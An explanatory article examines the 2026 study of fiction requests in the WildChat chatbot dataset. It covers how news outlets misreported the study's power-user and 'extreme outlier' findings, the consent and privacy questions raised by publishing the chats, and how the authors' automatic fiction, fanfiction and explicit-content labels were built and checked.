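# The study that found 2% of users behind 80% of ChatGPT fiction: what it measured and what it shows

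## What did the study find, and what did the news reports make of it?

People ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for love scenes and television episodes as well as for emails and computer code. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that have learned from an enormous body of text how to continue whatever text they receive. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often people ask for fiction, because the companies that run the chatbots keep the records private. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) tried to find out in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, using a public collection of chat records.

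Neel Gupta and Melanie Walsh work at the University of Washington's Information School (Walsh also belongs to the English department), and Maria Antoniak is a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder. Their mix of fields shows in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which is partly a data analysis and partly a literary essay. Most of the argument about AI and literature had concerned professional writers who use the tools, and the three wanted to know about readers. They presented an early version at the MFS Cultural AI Conference at Purdue University on 19 September 2025 and posted the full paper in June 2026 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers without waiting for a journal. They described it as "provisionally forthcoming" in *MFS: Modern Fiction Studies*, a journal of literary scholarship, so the reporters who covered it in July were working from a preprint.

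A prompt is the text a person types to the chatbot. The study counts conversations, and a conversation is one chat session, from the first prompt to the last reply. It may contain several stories or no finished story. Fanfiction means stories that use characters or settings from existing works, such as a new adventure for Harry Potter. A power user is someone whose use is far above average, which in this study means the top 2% of people by number of conversations.

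### The main results

The records came from WildChat, a dataset that the Allen Institute for AI collected through a free chatbot whose users agreed to have their conversations published. Gupta and colleagues used the 573,453 English conversations in its first release, which covers April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

Of those conversations, Gupta and colleagues classified 195,271, or 34%, as requests for fiction. They counted 95,450 of these as fanfiction (49%) and 52,231 as sexually explicit (27%), with some counted as both. Among the people who asked for fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, which was the figure that made the headlines.

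Because a few users accounted for most of the fiction, its share fell from 34% to 7.1% when the authors kept only one conversation per user. "A third" is therefore a share of conversations, and a poor guide to how many users wanted a story.

Gupta and colleagues also described two habits among heavy users. "Infinite story demanders" ask for the same or nearly the same story over long periods, while "story cyclers" repeat one story for a while and then move to another. They did not report how many people fit either description. Their clearest example of an infinite story demander is the most prolific fiction user in the dataset, who started one story thousands of times over several months. The story is set in the world of *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, a 2017 visual novel (a game that the player mostly reads) that opens as a high-school dating game and turns into psychological horror. In most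 versions, a character named Natsuki goes into labour in the school clubroom.

The essay also uses these findings to make an argument about the future of reading. It suggests that chatbots may produce a "solipsistic reader-writer", someone who directs and reads fiction alone with a machine. Its authors concede that they do not know who the WildChat users are, why they wanted the stories, or whether they showed them to anyone.

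### How one user became the story

The press took about a week to notice the paper. Automaton, a gaming news outlet with Japanese and English editions, credited the Japanese site ITmedia with spotting it, and so did Jody Macgregor in PC Gamer's *Researchers studying ChatGPT conversations surprised to find one power user churning out thousands of pregnancy stories*. The best record of what happened next is *Doki Doki Literature Club! Birthing Fanfiction / Extreme Outlier ChatGPT User*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes. The site was still checking the submission, so its counts may be inaccurate.

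By that account, Automaton published its report on 1 July 2026 and shared the English version on X the same day. That post drew over 1.9 million views and 35,000 likes within a day. Dexerto, a news account with a large following on X, also posted about the study that day and reached over 4.4 million views and 66,000 likes. Someone quoted Dexerto's post to joke that the person was living among us and was probably mortified. The joke got 60,000 likes, almost as many as Dexerto's post, with roughly a quarter of the views.

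Outlets in several countries then published rewritten versions of the story. Simone Tagliaferri covered it on 2 July for the Italian site Multiplayer.it, and the Indian outlet Outlook Respawn followed a day later with *Study Finds AI Fiction is Dominated by Power Users* (2026). Spanish-language coverage appeared on 7 July. On 10 July, IBTimes UK published *ChatGPT Study Reveals 2% of Users Drove 80% of AI Stories* (2026), and InternetUA published *Вчені знайшли найдивнішого користувача ChatGPT* (2026) ("Scientists have found ChatGPT's strangest user") in Ukrainian. InternetUA took the story from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which had taken it from the American technology site Futurism. By 6 July, Know Your Meme had published a guide to the joke, *Where Did The 'Doki Doki Literature Club! Birthing Fanfiction' Meme Come From?* (2026), which records that discussion had moved from the research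 to the anonymous person.

### The reports against the paper

The 2% refers to people who asked for fiction through one research chatbot, but several reports left that out. IBTimes UK had "2% of Users" in a headline that begins "ChatGPT Study", and Outlook Respawn wrote "the top 2% of users". A reader would naturally take either to mean 2% of everyone who uses ChatGPT. Even if ChatGPT had only a hundred million users, that would be two million people, whereas Automaton, working from the paper's estimate of about 10,000 users, arrived at roughly 200. Read literally, InternetUA's sentence means that 2% of the superusers produce 80% of the fiction, when the 2% are the superusers. PC Gamer got the figure right by quoting the paper's sentence, including the phrase "within the fiction subset".

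IBTimes UK did better in its subheading, which uses the phrase "creative accounts", although WildChat has no accounts and the researchers had to estimate which conversations came from the same user from scrambled internet addresses. The caption under its AI-generated illustration is worse, describing the researchers as "analysing millions of historical ChatGPT logs" when they analysed 573,453. This was probably an honest mistake, since Gupta and colleagues themselves describe WildChat as including millions of conversations, but they studied only the English part of the first release.

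Other errors are smaller. *Qué revela el mayor estudio sobre ficción creada con ChatGPT* (2026), on the Spanish-language site Periodismo.com, attributes the study to the universities of Washington and Cornell, but the paper lists no Cornell affiliation. Cornell was for many years the home of arXiv, which may explain the mistake. Some reports also gave a lower number of childbirth stories than the study did. Tagliaferri's headline, *Un utente ha fatto scrivere a ChatGPT centinaia di storie*, gave hundreds, and PlayGround.ru's *Поклонник Doki Doki Literature Club! сгенерировал через ChatGPT более 1 000 рассказов* gave more than 1,000. Gupta and colleagues wrote "thousands", and they were counting how often the person *started* the story.

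Automaton's report is the most careful of the early ones. It explains how the researchers identified fiction and warns that WildChat's users do not represent ChatGPT's users in general. However, it attributes over 150,000 fiction prompts to the 200 or so heavy users, when the study counted conversations, each of which can contain many prompts. It also gives about 52,000 explicit fiction conversations and then "another 67,000" that carry the dataset's label "toxic", which wrongly implies that the two groups are separate. The categories overlap, so adding the figures would count some conversations twice. Tagliaferri also has "another 67,000", and both reports round the explicit share up from 27% to "nearly 30%".

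Automaton misread the figure for repetition when it reported that 69% of the prompts from the top 2% were repetitive. Gupta and colleagues calculated a repetition rate for each of 88 heavy users and averaged those rates to get 69%, so a person with a thousand conversations counts as much as a person with ten thousand. The share of all their prompts that were repeats is quite possibly higher, because the average rate for the ten most prolific users was 85%.

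The news reports also handled the ranking of fictional worlds poorly. *Doki Doki Literature Club!* ranks first in the study, with 22,381 conversations, as both Automaton and Dexerto reported. But the study attributes this to a few heavy users and adds that the game drops sharply when each user counts only once. Macgregor told PC Gamer's readers that the one user had skewed the numbers. Neither Macgregor nor Automaton mentioned the corresponding correction to the headline result, from 34% to 7.1%, which would have told readers more about ordinary users than anything else in the paper.

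The joke takes its name from the phrase "extreme outlier", which does not appear in the June text. The wording there is "particularly prolific outlier". Automaton put "extreme outlier" in quotation marks in its post on X and wrote in its article that the paper "dubs" the user one. Know Your Meme attributed the phrase to the researchers and gave reasons for their choice. Automaton had learned of the study from a Japanese report, so the phrase may have arisen in translation, though that is a guess.

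Know Your Meme presents the person as one of several "statistically unusual users" whose habits "differed significantly" from the rest of the dataset. Gupta and colleagues did not test for such a difference. They do call the person an outlier, but add in the same sentence that many other prolific users ask for fiction in much the same way. They treat the childbirth story as an extreme case of a common habit. Automaton reported this, but it was mostly left out once the story reached social media.

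The news reports made the prompts sound more uniform than the paper does. Know Your Meme's guide says that, according to the researchers, it really was the same story every time. It also quotes Dexerto's longer article as saying that every prompt broke off mid-scream. In the paper, various characters are pregnant, Natsuki is the one in labour in most versions but not all, and the prompts cut off mid-sentence in many interactions.

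Some writers went further and made claims about users' motives and behavior. InternetUA reported that such people are most often driven by a wish to read endless alternative endings. Gupta and colleagues argue for something similar, but say they don't know for sure and that only talking to users would settle it. Macgregor called AI-generated fan stories "inherently isolated and masturbatory" compared with the communal kind, and one of Tagliaferri's subheadings translates as "AI used for masturbating". The association has some basis in the study, since the researchers compare this kind of reading with pornography at some length. But chat records show only what users typed and what came back, not what they were doing at the time.

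Some readers misunderstood where the chats came from. One commenter under Automaton's article complained that researchers could evidently read every conversation with ChatGPT, and a user on X asked why the researchers had access to this person's chats at all. Automaton had explained that the chats came from a separate free chatbot whose users had agreed to have their chats released, and another commenter quoted that passage in reply.

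## Where did the conversations come from, and had the users agreed to this?

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, collected the WildChat conversations through two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models and datasets. One chatbot passed each prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other to GPT-4, which OpenAI offered only to paying customers at the time. Visitors did not have to open an account or give any personal details.

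### What WildChat contains

The first release holds 1,039,785 conversations, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), another study that uses the data. The conversations run from 9 April 2023 to about the end of April 2024 and cover more than a dozen languages, with English making up slightly over half. Each record contains the full text of the conversation, the time, the user's country and state, which the makers estimated from the IP address, and some technical details that a browser sends with every request. A conversation is also labelled "toxic" if either of two automatic filters flagged any part of it.

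The makers published a hash of each IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, instead of the address itself. A hash is a string of characters that looks random but is always the same for the same address. Readers of the dataset can therefore see that two conversations came from the same connection, but not which connection it was. All of Gupta and colleagues' findings about power users depend on the hashes. Without them, the thousands of childbirth stories could have been the work of many people. The makers apparently added the hashes later, since Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) mention in *Trust No Bot*, a study of privacy in WildChat, that the hashes and countries were released in what was then the newest version.

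Studies report different numbers of English conversations. Gupta and colleagues have 573,453, while *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* starts from 478,498. The missing conversations are very probably those labelled toxic. Gupta and colleagues counted 94,870 of these in English, and subtracting them leaves 478,583, within a hundred of the lower figure. The difference matters when comparing studies, because 35% of the fiction is labelled toxic and would be missing from the smaller version.

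The institute kept collecting conversations, and a later release is called WildChat-4.8M. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used it to repeat an analysis they had first run on the logs of Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Copilot. They filtered out 3,099 hashed addresses, which accounted for 677,000 conversations, leaving 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, dated between March 2023 and July 2025. (Even with the filtered conversations added back, the total is about 3.2 million, not 4.8 million. The toxic conversations may again explain the difference.) The later months have oddly large spikes in daily conversations and addresses. To avoid most of them, Hicke and Tomlinson considered only conversations from before September 2024. Gupta and colleagues used only the first release, so the spikes do not affect their figures.

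### Why outside researchers rely on it

Hicke and Tomlinson needed WildChat because they could not release the Bing Copilot logs for others to check. Companies do publish their own research, such as OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI released it in September 2025 and described it as the largest study of consumer use to date. Outsiders can read the results of such studies, but they cannot study the chats themselves to answer other questions.

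The companies had little reason to ask about fiction, for example. Gupta and colleagues complain that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic or pornographic conversations, although journalists have written a lot about AI girlfriends and boyfriends. They take this as a sign that the companies are not being forthright. That may be too harsh, since they also allow that the companies may have put such chats under a broad heading like "Content Creation and Communication". Either way, the reports don't show how much erotica people ask for.

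WildChat has a few public alternatives, but each has a problem for this purpose. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots and pick the better answer, so many of its prompts are probably tests. ShareGPT consists of chats that people chose to show to others, which would leave out most of what they preferred to keep private. Mireshghallah and colleagues also criticise its compilers for gathering the chats without users' consent. WildChat is also skewed, towards technically minded people and towards chats that they might avoid on a service that identified them. Gupta and colleagues still consider it probably the best public dataset, and it is hard to think of a better one for studying private reading habits.

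### What the users agreed to

Visitors to the chatbots were asked for consent twice. They first saw an agreement that set out the terms on which the institute would collect, use and share the data. A second pop-up read, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." The dataset includes only people who accepted and went on to chat.

This is much more than most internet users get before researchers study them. One commenter under Automaton's article saw nothing wrong with the arrangement as long as the terms had been clear and "not just buried in the middle of some lengthy ToS" (terms of service). The second pop-up easily meets that condition. Another thought the worst part was that the user had been told explicitly and went ahead anyway.

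But people often click through pop-ups without reading them. Gupta and colleagues wonder how many users read the agreement or understood it, and have no figures on this. Mireshghallah and colleagues found private emails about money, access codes for software, and one real passport number in the chats. This is indirect evidence that some users had not taken in the word "published", though some may not have cared. Mireshghallah and colleagues also point out that the records don't show whether users thought they were addressing the chatbot, the company behind the model, or the researchers collecting the data.

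Users can also reveal information about other people, who never agreed to share it. The examples in *Trust No Bot* include a professor's letter of recommendation for a student and a complaint about a girlfriend who had posted a video with another boy. Gupta and colleagues guess that some users had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT was banned. Those users may have had no way to use GPT-4 without clicking OK, which makes their consent a little less free, although nobody had to use the chatbot for anything private.

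### What the automatic clean-up missed

Before release, the makers ran the text through Presidio, a Microsoft program that finds and removes personal details such as names and email addresses. Presidio works by rules and often misses details typed in an unusual format.

Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to measure what remained. Antoniak, a co-first author of that study, worked at the Allen Institute at the time, so at least one of the people who later published the childbirth story knew the risks of this dataset well.

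The researchers drew 5,000 English conversations at random, taking only one per hashed address so that heavy users would not dominate. They dropped conversations with very little text from the user and those that opened with the same 20 characters as another. A commercial Microsoft detector then searched the sample for more than 20 kinds of personal information. GPT-4 sorted the conversations by task, such as translation or story writing, and marked those that touched on sensitive topics. To check GPT-4's work, the researchers read 20 of the conversations it had assigned to each category. On average, it was right 89% of the time for tasks and 87% for sensitive topics, after they discarded the sensitive topic on which it did worst. This check can find conversations that GPT-4 wrongly marked as sensitive, but it cannot show how many sensitive ones it missed.

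A detector found personal information in more than 70% of the queries, even after the makers' clean-up. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive topic that such detectors do not look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. The detector found personal information even in translation requests, in 48% of them, probably because people paste in whole letters and messages.

The 70% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most of it consists of the names of people and organisations, and a detector cannot distinguish a neighbour from a fictional character. A request for a scene with Harry Potter, for example, contains a person's name. The detector also mistook pieces of computer code for web addresses, and every string it labelled as an international bank account number was something else, usually an access code for software. Email and street addresses were rarer but are more worrying. When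 the researchers read through them, they found that nearly all were labelled correctly and many belonged to real people.

Mireshghallah and colleagues devoted a separate section to stories, which pose a special difficulty. A user may put a real acquaintance into an erotic story, and no program can reliably separate that name from the invented ones around it. Removing every name would still leave the subject of the story, which may be what the user would least like others to know. For this reason the researchers counted both erotica and fandom (enthusiasm for particular shows, books or games) as sensitive topics. They complained that earlier work had ignored or played down the erotic stories, noted that the same users often asked for them repeatedly, and called for more attention to the subject, which it received two years later.

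They told WildChat's makers about the sensitive examples before publishing. Gupta and colleagues say the makers then took steps to remove the additional information, but don't specify what was removed. The stories mostly stayed, given how much explicit fiction the later study found. Correcting the public copy also doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

### Whether the authors should have published the chats

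Gupta and colleagues defend their decision by arguing that the users gave explicit consent and that researchers and the public urgently need to know what people do with these systems. They present this as a trade-off. Some risk to users may remain, but they judge that the makers and later researchers have reduced it enough.

The researchers did not seek approval from the University of Washington's institutional review board, the ethics committee that has to approve research on human subjects at an American university. The researchers explained in a footnote that this was "because the data was already publicly shared". This is ordinary practice. Dym and Fiesler (2020), in *Ethical and privacy considerations for research using online fandom data*, explain that many boards do not count work on public data as human-subjects research, because it typically involves no direct contact with people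 and no collection of identifying details. They also think that researchers rely on this rule too heavily. The rule only determines whether a project needs approval, and the footnote does not address whether it is wise to quote a particular person.

For their own evidence, they interviewed 25 fans and then surveyed 4,117 fanfiction readers and writers recruited on Tumblr and Twitter. Fewer than 10% used their real name in online fandom, and only 6.7% had no privacy concerns. The most common worry, which 34.5% chose, was that people in their real lives would find out what specific kinds of content they read, made or shared. Far fewer, 5.9%, said they had experienced a privacy violation in fandom. People who answer a survey about privacy may worry about it more than most, so these percentages are a rough guide at best.

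The fans most feared amplification, meaning that someone would carry their work to an audience it was never meant for. They were more comfortable with academic research than with journalism, partly because fewer people read it, and more comfortable with statistics than with close study of individual works. One of them did not want to appear in any article that was "negative or sneering in tone". In this case, being studied by researchers rather than journalists did not protect anyone for long, because the press soon picked up the paper. PC Gamer referred to the user as "our friend" and ended its article with the phrase "imagining pregnant teenagers". InternetUA based its report on a Futurism article whose web address contains the word "degenerate".

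Dym and Fiesler accept research on public data, but they advise asking permission where possible. Where it isn't possible, they recommend rewording what people wrote, because a reader can often trace an exact quotation to its source even without the writer's name. They also recommend spending time in a community before writing about it and collecting no more data than the analysis needs.

This advice does not fit WildChat perfectly. Fans who post stories have chosen to show them to other fans, but usually nobody has asked them about research. WildChat's users agreed to research use, but many of them may not have had a human reader in mind. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the general danger, citing Dym and Fiesler on how public material can hurt people when it reaches the wrong audience.

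An exact quotation from WildChat leads to a conversation in a public dataset, and the hashed address then leads to everything else in the dataset from the same connection. Neither gives a name, but a person who has had thousands of conversations could be identified by a detail revealed in just one. Searching takes no special skill. *WildVis* (2024) presents a free search tool for the chats and lists studying a single user's conversation patterns among its uses. An early version of the tool drew more than 18,000 visits from 962 addresses in two months. Gupta and colleagues have since released the fiction conversations as a separate collection, with a website where anyone can explore them. This helps other researchers check the work, but it also makes the most private part of WildChat easier to browse.

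The study's totals and percentages seem easy to defend, because they expose no one and no other public source could have supplied them. The long quotation from the childbirth story is harder to justify. Gupta and colleagues could not have asked permission, because the chatbot had no accounts through which to contact users, but they could have paraphrased. The essay does need some exact quotation to show how users reword a prompt from one attempt to the next, but for that it uses a different user's time-travel romance, which is much less embarrassing. A short description of the childbirth story and a count would have supported nearly the same claims as the quotation.

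A paraphrase might not have prevented the joke, because many people would have found thousands of childbirth stories about one video-game character funny in any wording. But it would have given people less to joke about. The Automaton and Dexerto posts that spread the story on X both showed the quoted dialogue, according to Know Your Meme.

None of the coverage described above names the user. Dym and Fiesler also advise researchers to share their findings with the people they have studied, which was not directly possible in this case. If the user has heard of the study, it was probably through the joke.

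## What counted as fiction, and what kinds of story did people ask for?

Because 573,453 conversations were too many to read by hand, Gupta and colleagues identified the fiction automatically, first with a simple word search and then with a language model. The two methods found similar shares of fiction, 35% and 34%, but often classified the same conversation differently.

### The two counts

The word search found 200,334 conversations in which users had typed "story", "dialogue", "script" or "scene". Anyone can repeat such a search in minutes, but it wrongly counts programmers who want help with a script, and it can miss users who write the opening lines of a story for the chatbot to continue. It may have missed the childbirth prompt that made the news, since the part that Gupta and colleagues print contains none of the four words.

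The researchers made the other count with o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They showed it the first three prompts and replies of each conversation and asked whether the user wanted fiction, whether it was fanfiction, and whether it was sexually explicit. This cost almost $1,000 and took several days. The model labelled 195,271 conversations as fiction, and the rest of the study depends on those labels.

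The two sets overlapped by only about half. That could mean roughly 100,000 shared conversations, or about 132,000 if the researchers measured the overlap as a share of the two sets combined. Either way, more than 60,000 of the conversations that o4-mini labelled as fiction contain none of the four words, and more than 60,000 that contain at least one were not labelled as fiction. The near-match between 35% and 34% is therefore mostly luck and is no evidence that either figure is right.

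Gupta and colleagues defined fiction broadly. They told the model to count anything "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts", including alternate histories and what-if scenarios, but not purely factual questions about existing fictional worlds. They also gave the model one worked example, in which a user asks "What if Arya was a Lady?", about a character in *Game of Thrones*, and the chatbot answers with a few sentences of speculation. The correct labels were fiction and fanfiction, although nobody in the exchange tells a story. They chose an indirect request because they wanted to catch more than prompts beginning "Write me a story". They told the model to "err on the side of inclusiveness" in doubtful cases. One of their borderline examples is a request for a character profile of Pamela Anderson, a real actress.

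Before running o4-mini, the researchers set aside conversations containing any of 26 phrases that suggested something other than fiction. Many of the phrases come from programming ("python", "debug", "traceback") and others from job applications and study ("cover letter", "literature review"). The list also includes the names of two image generators, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. People often ask a chatbot to write picture descriptions for these programs, and the descriptions are imaginative enough that o4-mini might well have classified them as fiction. Filtering saved money but probably excluded some stories, because "email" is on the list and characters sometimes send emails.

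Other counts from the same dataset show how much the definition matters. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset, ran an automatic classifier on 1,000 conversations and put 61.9% of the English ones under "assisting or creative writing", a category broad enough to include a good deal of ordinary writing help. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Antoniak and Walsh also worked on, looked only for requests for stories and found them in 10.8% of prompts.

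The 10.8% and 34% figures come from counts that differ in almost every way, so the first does not correct the second. Deshmukh and colleagues used the later and larger release of WildChat, counted single prompts instead of conversations, and dropped prompts of fewer than 20 words. That left 2,560,447 prompts, and another model, Qwen3.5-9B, labelled 275,635 of them as story requests. In a hand check of 100 prompts, it caught every story, but about a fifth of the prompts it labelled as stories were something else. If that error rate held throughout, the share would be nearer 8%. The lower figures are probably the better guide to how often people ask a chatbot to tell them a story, while "a third" is better read as the share of conversations with some make-believe in them.

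### How accurate the labels are

To check o4-mini's work, all three authors of the original study read 300 randomly chosen conversations and labelled them by hand. They first measured how well they agreed with each other, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Simple agreement is a poor measure here, because people who label at random will often agree by luck. If two people each called a random 34% of conversations fiction, they would still give the same label about 55% of the time. Kappa takes the agreement above that level and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve above it:

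kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The authors averaged 0.90 for fiction, which means they gave the same label to roughly 96% of the conversations. Their scores were a little lower for fanfiction and explicit content, which are more subjective.

They then settled on one set of labels and compared it with o4-mini's. For the fiction label, precision is the share of conversations o4-mini called fiction that really were fiction, and recall is the share of all the fiction conversations that it found.

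| Label | Authors' agreement (kappa) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.90 | 97% | 94% |
| Fanfiction | 0.82 | 94% | 85% |
| Explicit | 0.80 | 84% | 69% |

These two figures can be used to correct the totals. Multiplying the number of labelled conversations by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds back the cases the model missed. For fiction, 195,271 × 0.97 ÷ 0.94 gives about 201,500 conversations, or 35% of the total. For fanfiction, 95,450 × 0.94 ÷ 0.85 gives about 105,600. Gupta and colleagues labelled 57,724 conversations as explicit, including those outside fiction, and the same calculation raises this to about 70,300. They are therefore right that their figures are, if anything, too low, though the difference is small for fiction as a whole.

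These corrections are rough because they rest on a sample of only 300 conversations. If the sample resembled the dataset, o4-mini labeled only about 102 of those conversations as fiction, 50 as fanfiction and 30 as explicit. The recall for explicit content would then depend on about 36 real cases, of which the model found 25. With so few cases, the 95% margin of error puts the true recall between about 53% and 82%, and the true number of explicit conversations between roughly 59,000 and 91,000. For fiction, the same calculation gives 195,000 to 216,000, which is close to the reported figure.

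Another weakness is that they chose conversations at random, so most of the fiction in the sample probably came from the few heavy users who wrote most of the fiction in the dataset. The check may therefore show little about how o4-mini handles everyone else. Deshmukh and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested their story formats and explicit labels by taking no more than one prompt per hashed address.

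The accuracy figures are least helpful for the 7.1%, the share of fiction when each user counts once. False alarms distort the share more when few conversations are fiction than when a third are. If o4-mini mislabelled non-fiction as fiction at the same rate in that smaller sample, about a fifth of the 7.1% would be false alarms. After allowing for the fiction it missed, the real share would be about 6%. That estimate is rough because it rests on about three wrong labels among the 300.

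### Fanfiction, erotica and "toxic" stories

Of the fiction conversations, 49% were fanfiction, 27% were explicit and 35% were "toxic", three categories that overlap.

Gupta and colleagues showed o4-mini what fanfiction is with examples such as "Sonic and Pikachu explore Hogwarts." Their definition of explicit content covers sexual acts and dialogue, as well as heavy innuendo. It also counts attempts, so a conversation was still explicit if a user asked for an erotic scene and the chatbot refused. The 27% therefore measures what people asked for, including requests the chatbot refused.

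Zhao and colleagues, who built WildChat, assigned the "toxic" label using two filters, OpenAI's Moderation tool and an open-source program called Detoxify, which often gave different results. At least one filter flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers read some of the messages that only one filter had flagged, they judged most of them to be toxic.

Of the user messages that the Moderation tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual, although the word "toxic" suggests hate speech and threats. In the fiction subset, "toxic" probably means mostly the same as "explicit", with some insults and obscenities from fictional characters mixed in. More of the fiction is labeled toxic than explicit, probably because the filters were applied to every message while o4-mini was given only the first three exchanges. A romance that turned sexual in the fifth exchange could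 be labeled toxic but not explicit. Fiction also makes up 71% of all the toxic English conversations, so removing the toxic part of WildChat to get a cleaner dataset would mostly remove stories.

Even that doesn't remove all the erotica. Deshmukh and colleagues found many explicit prompts in the part of the dataset that neither filter had flagged. They labelled 43.5% of their story prompts explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat as a whole. The 43.5% is far above 27%, but their definition also included fetishes and "body humor", which they found hard to separate from eroticism. They also counted every prompt, so a person who sent fifty explicit prompts in one conversation would count fifty times. Their labels were more reliable than the earlier ones, with 90% precision and 97% recall, so some of the difference may be erotica that o4-mini missed, though it's impossible to tell how much from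 the published figures.

Most prompts in the follow-up were requests for prose. Some were for scripts or for roleplay, in which the user and the chatbot each speak as a character.

### The most popular fictional worlds

Gupta and colleagues used a program that picks out names from text to find which fictional worlds people wrote about. They ran it on the opening exchanges of each fiction conversation. They then matched the most common names to books, games and shows by hand, and found that four worlds appeared most often.

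| Fictional world | What it is | Names that pointed to it | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doki Doki Literature Club!* | Horror visual novel | Natsuki, Sayori, Yuri, Monika | 22,381 |
| *Freedom Planet* | Platform game with animal heroes | Lilac, Milla, Carol | 5,204 |
| *League of Legends* | Online battle game | Ahri, Sona, Syndra | 4,514 |
| *Naruto* | Japanese comic and TV series about ninjas | Naruto, Sasuke | 4,342 |

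*Doki Doki Literature Club!* alone accounts for 11.5% of the fiction, more than the other three combined. When each user is limited to one conversation, *Game of Thrones* and *Pokémon* replace it at the top, alongside *Naruto* and *Freedom Planet*. This second ranking is the better guide to what people in general like, but the paper gives no counts for it.

The paper contrasts the table with Archive of Our Own (AO3), the large fanfiction site where *Harry Potter*, *Star Wars* and Marvel dominate, and takes the difference as a sign of how "multimedia and multicultural" most of the fiction is. Four titles are weak evidence for that, especially since the paper also attributes the selection more to a few heavy users than to broad tastes. With *Game of Thrones* and *Pokémon* on the list, WildChat looks more like the rest of the internet than the contrast suggests.

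It is odd that *Freedom Planet* remains when each person is counted only once. It is a small independent game, so one would expect it to drop out, as *Doki Doki Literature Club!* does. It may have a devoted following among people who use free chatbots. Or the matching may be wrong, since the names of its characters Carol and Lilac have other common uses. Carol is an ordinary first name, and lilac is a colour and a flower.

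### What a typical request looks like

Half of the fiction conversations opened with a prompt of more than 103 words, much longer than the one-line requests researchers have tended to use to test chatbots' writing. The average reply was 385 words. Deshmukh and colleagues found slightly higher figures in the later release, medians of 114 words for the prompt and 450 for the reply, though they had left out the shortest prompts.

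Some long prompts contain text that the user copied from elsewhere, or part of the chatbot's previous reply, so length is not always a sign of care. But many people knew in detail what they wanted. The user who asked for the time-travel romance wrote 182 words covering the two main characters, their jobs, the forced marriage they had to prevent, the name of a high school and the purchase of a scarf. The only instruction about the characters' conversations was "Add some dialogues." The chatbot turned this prompt into a story of 679 words.

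A shorter prompt shows how closely these requests can resemble the way fans already search for stories. On AO3, writers and volunteers tag each story with its fictional world, characters, couple, and anything else a reader might want to know, such as "Enemies to Lovers". A reader can combine several tags to see only the stories that match them all.

One WildChat user asked for a scene from *Persona 4*, a Japanese role-playing game about teenagers who investigate a series of murders. The user wanted two of the teenagers, Naoto and Kanji, to reveal that they are evil. Part of the request translates quite easily into tags. The world is *Persona 4*, the couple is Kanji and Naoto (fans call the pairing "KanNao"), and the theme is that both are villains. The rest is more detailed than tags usually are. The user wanted Naoto to be a "sultry" and "arrogant diva" and Kanji to be a "power-hungry buff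 brute". Each had to be extremely romantic and overprotective towards the other, and both needed new outfits.

GPT-4 answered with a 332-word scene in screenplay format. Kanji and Naoto walk arm in arm into a food court, where their friends are chatting, and Kanji asks whether they make a great couple. The user had not mentioned a food court, but in the game the friends do meet in one, at a department store called Junes. The model had learned this from its training text, along with the names of the rest of the group. Gupta and colleagues were impressed by this accuracy, and it must be part of the appeal, since fans tend to notice when a story gets their favourite world wrong.

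AO3 can only return stories that somebody has already written. A person looking for an unusual combination may find two stories or none, and would then have to write one, ask someone else to, or give up. A chatbot always returns a story, though it may not be a good one.

### Are the users making enough choices?

People disagree about whether someone who types such a prompt has made anything. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, an essay for *The New Yorker*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) argued that art comes from making a great many choices. Counting roughly one choice per word, he estimated that a writer makes about ten thousand choices in a ten-thousand-word story, while a person who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. He argued that the program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which makes the story bland, or by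 imitating one of them, which makes it derivative.

Chiang thinks the small choices made in writing each sentence matter as much as the few large ones about plot and premise, and that the skill lies in how they fit together. He therefore rejected in advance the objection that the hundred choices may be the important ones. He applied the argument to popular fiction as well as high art, and doubted that anyone could replace every sentence of a good thriller with another that means the same and have an equally entertaining book.

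By Chiang's measure, WildChat users do better than the person he imagined. In his example the prompt is one hundredth of the length of the story, while the typical WildChat prompt is about a quarter of the length of the average reply. This is mostly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seldom wrote more than a few hundred words at a time. With a model that writes whole chapters, the same hundred-word prompt would give a ratio close to Chiang's.

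Gupta and colleagues instead suggest that readers of some genres, such as fanfiction, may care only about the large choices of who the characters are, how they feel about each other and what happens. Fanfiction sites already sort stories by these choices. A chatbot lets the reader keep the large choices fixed and get new small ones each time.

This is a reasonable guess about what some readers want, but the tags support it less than they seem to. Readers who use tags to find a story may still give up on it if it's badly written, just as people who choose films by genre still care about the acting. The reply also doesn't mention that the two sides contradict each other on entertainment. Chiang said that sentences matter even in a thriller, while Gupta and colleagues think they may not matter to some readers of fanfiction.

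The follow-up study offers a little evidence that people put most of their effort into the large choices in a story. When users changed a story prompt and tried again, 40% of the changes that Deshmukh and colleagues classified concerned the plot and 14% the description of a character. Only 3% concerned dialogue, and 15% changed the wording of the prompt without changing the story. But users were editing instructions, and an instruction gives them no good way to ask for a better third sentence. A user who disliked the prose would probably just have run the prompt again.

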